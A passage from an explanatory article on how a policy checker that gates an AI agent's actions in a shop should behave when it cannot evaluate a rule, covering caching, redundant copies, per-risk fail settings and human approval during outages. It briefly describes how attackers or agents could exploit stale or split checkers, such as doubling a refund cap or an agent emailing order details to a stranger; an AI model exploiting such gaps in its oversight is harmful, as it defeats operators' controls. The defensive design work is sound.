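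The shop would miss any hold that an employee places after the list was last copied. If employees place six holds a day at random times, a 15-minute-old copy would be missing 0.06 holds on average, and a day-old copy would be missing six. Fraudsters can raise that number by opening accounts and requesting refunds while the list is out of date.

The checker can keep a copy of an "on hold" result for a day but discard a "clear" result after 15 minutes, because an old "clear" can let a fraudulent refund through, while an old "on hold" can only cause a false block. Once the copy expires, the checker again cannot evaluate R2.

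### Separate failure domains

Running two copies of the policy engine helps if they fail independently. If each copy is available 99.9% of the time, both would then be down together for about 30 seconds a year. But even copies on different machines can easily fail together, as the Kyverno incident shows.

Copies of the checker need to receive new rules at different times, as well as run in separate buildings. Google's copies in every region read the same bad policy, so separate buildings would not have helped. Cloudflare has begun to go further by running independent copies of its services for different groups of customers, so a fault in one copy does not affect the other groups.

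Running separate copies of the checker makes it harder to keep them consistent. With file-based rules in Kubernetes, each API server loads its own files and nothing synchronises them, so one server may block a request that another would allow. An attacker can keep retrying until a request reaches a server with older rules. Operators can detect mismatched rules by comparing the fingerprints that the servers publish. Running totals are harder to keep consistent. If two copies each enforce a $1,000 daily refund cap using only their own records, the agents can refund $2,000 a day. A shared record would prevent this, but both copies would then depend on it.

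### Choosing the failure setting by risk

An operator can also fail closed only where a wrong action would do serious harm. One Kubernetes example uses two webhooks. The first covers most requests and is set to "Ignore", while the second covers changes to access rights and is set to "Fail", with an exemption for users who hold an emergency permission. Some developers make the lenient setting the default for all operators. According to an older version of its *Admission Webhooks* documentation, KEDA, a tool that scales programs in Kubernetes, registers its checks as "Ignore", and operators should switch to "Fail" if validation must always happen.

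The shop could make these choices for the times when a rule has no answer:

| Proposed action | Setting | What the setting gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Run and log | The agent may read a record it should not see |
| Refund up to $50 | Run until unchecked refunds reach $500 in one outage | Up to $500 of fraud |
| Refund more than $50 | Block and retry | Honest customers wait |
| Clear a fraud hold | Block | A wrong hold lasts until the checker recovers |

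The small refunds have a cap because attackers may look for the lenient rows. An order lookup can be more harmful than it seems if the agent later emails the details to a stranger, so the shop should keep the rule on outside emails strict whenever it lets lookups run unchecked.

Kubernetes recommends that a request continue if a webhook meant to modify it fails, and that a later check test the final result. In an agent's checker, an optional step that rounds amounts or adds an order reference could likewise fail open, provided that a strict check then tests the exact call that will run.

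Another option is to have a person approve actions when the checker is unavailable, as Claude Code does when Anthropic has temporarily turned off auto mode on its servers. Work continues, though perhaps more slowly. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its business plans complete about 25% more proposed code changes, but the people who chose auto mode may have been more productive anyway. Reviewers also tend to approve by habit, so this option suits a short outage better than a long one.

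Someone also has to assign a setting to every new tool. Until then, the checker should block the tool whenever a rule cannot be evaluated.
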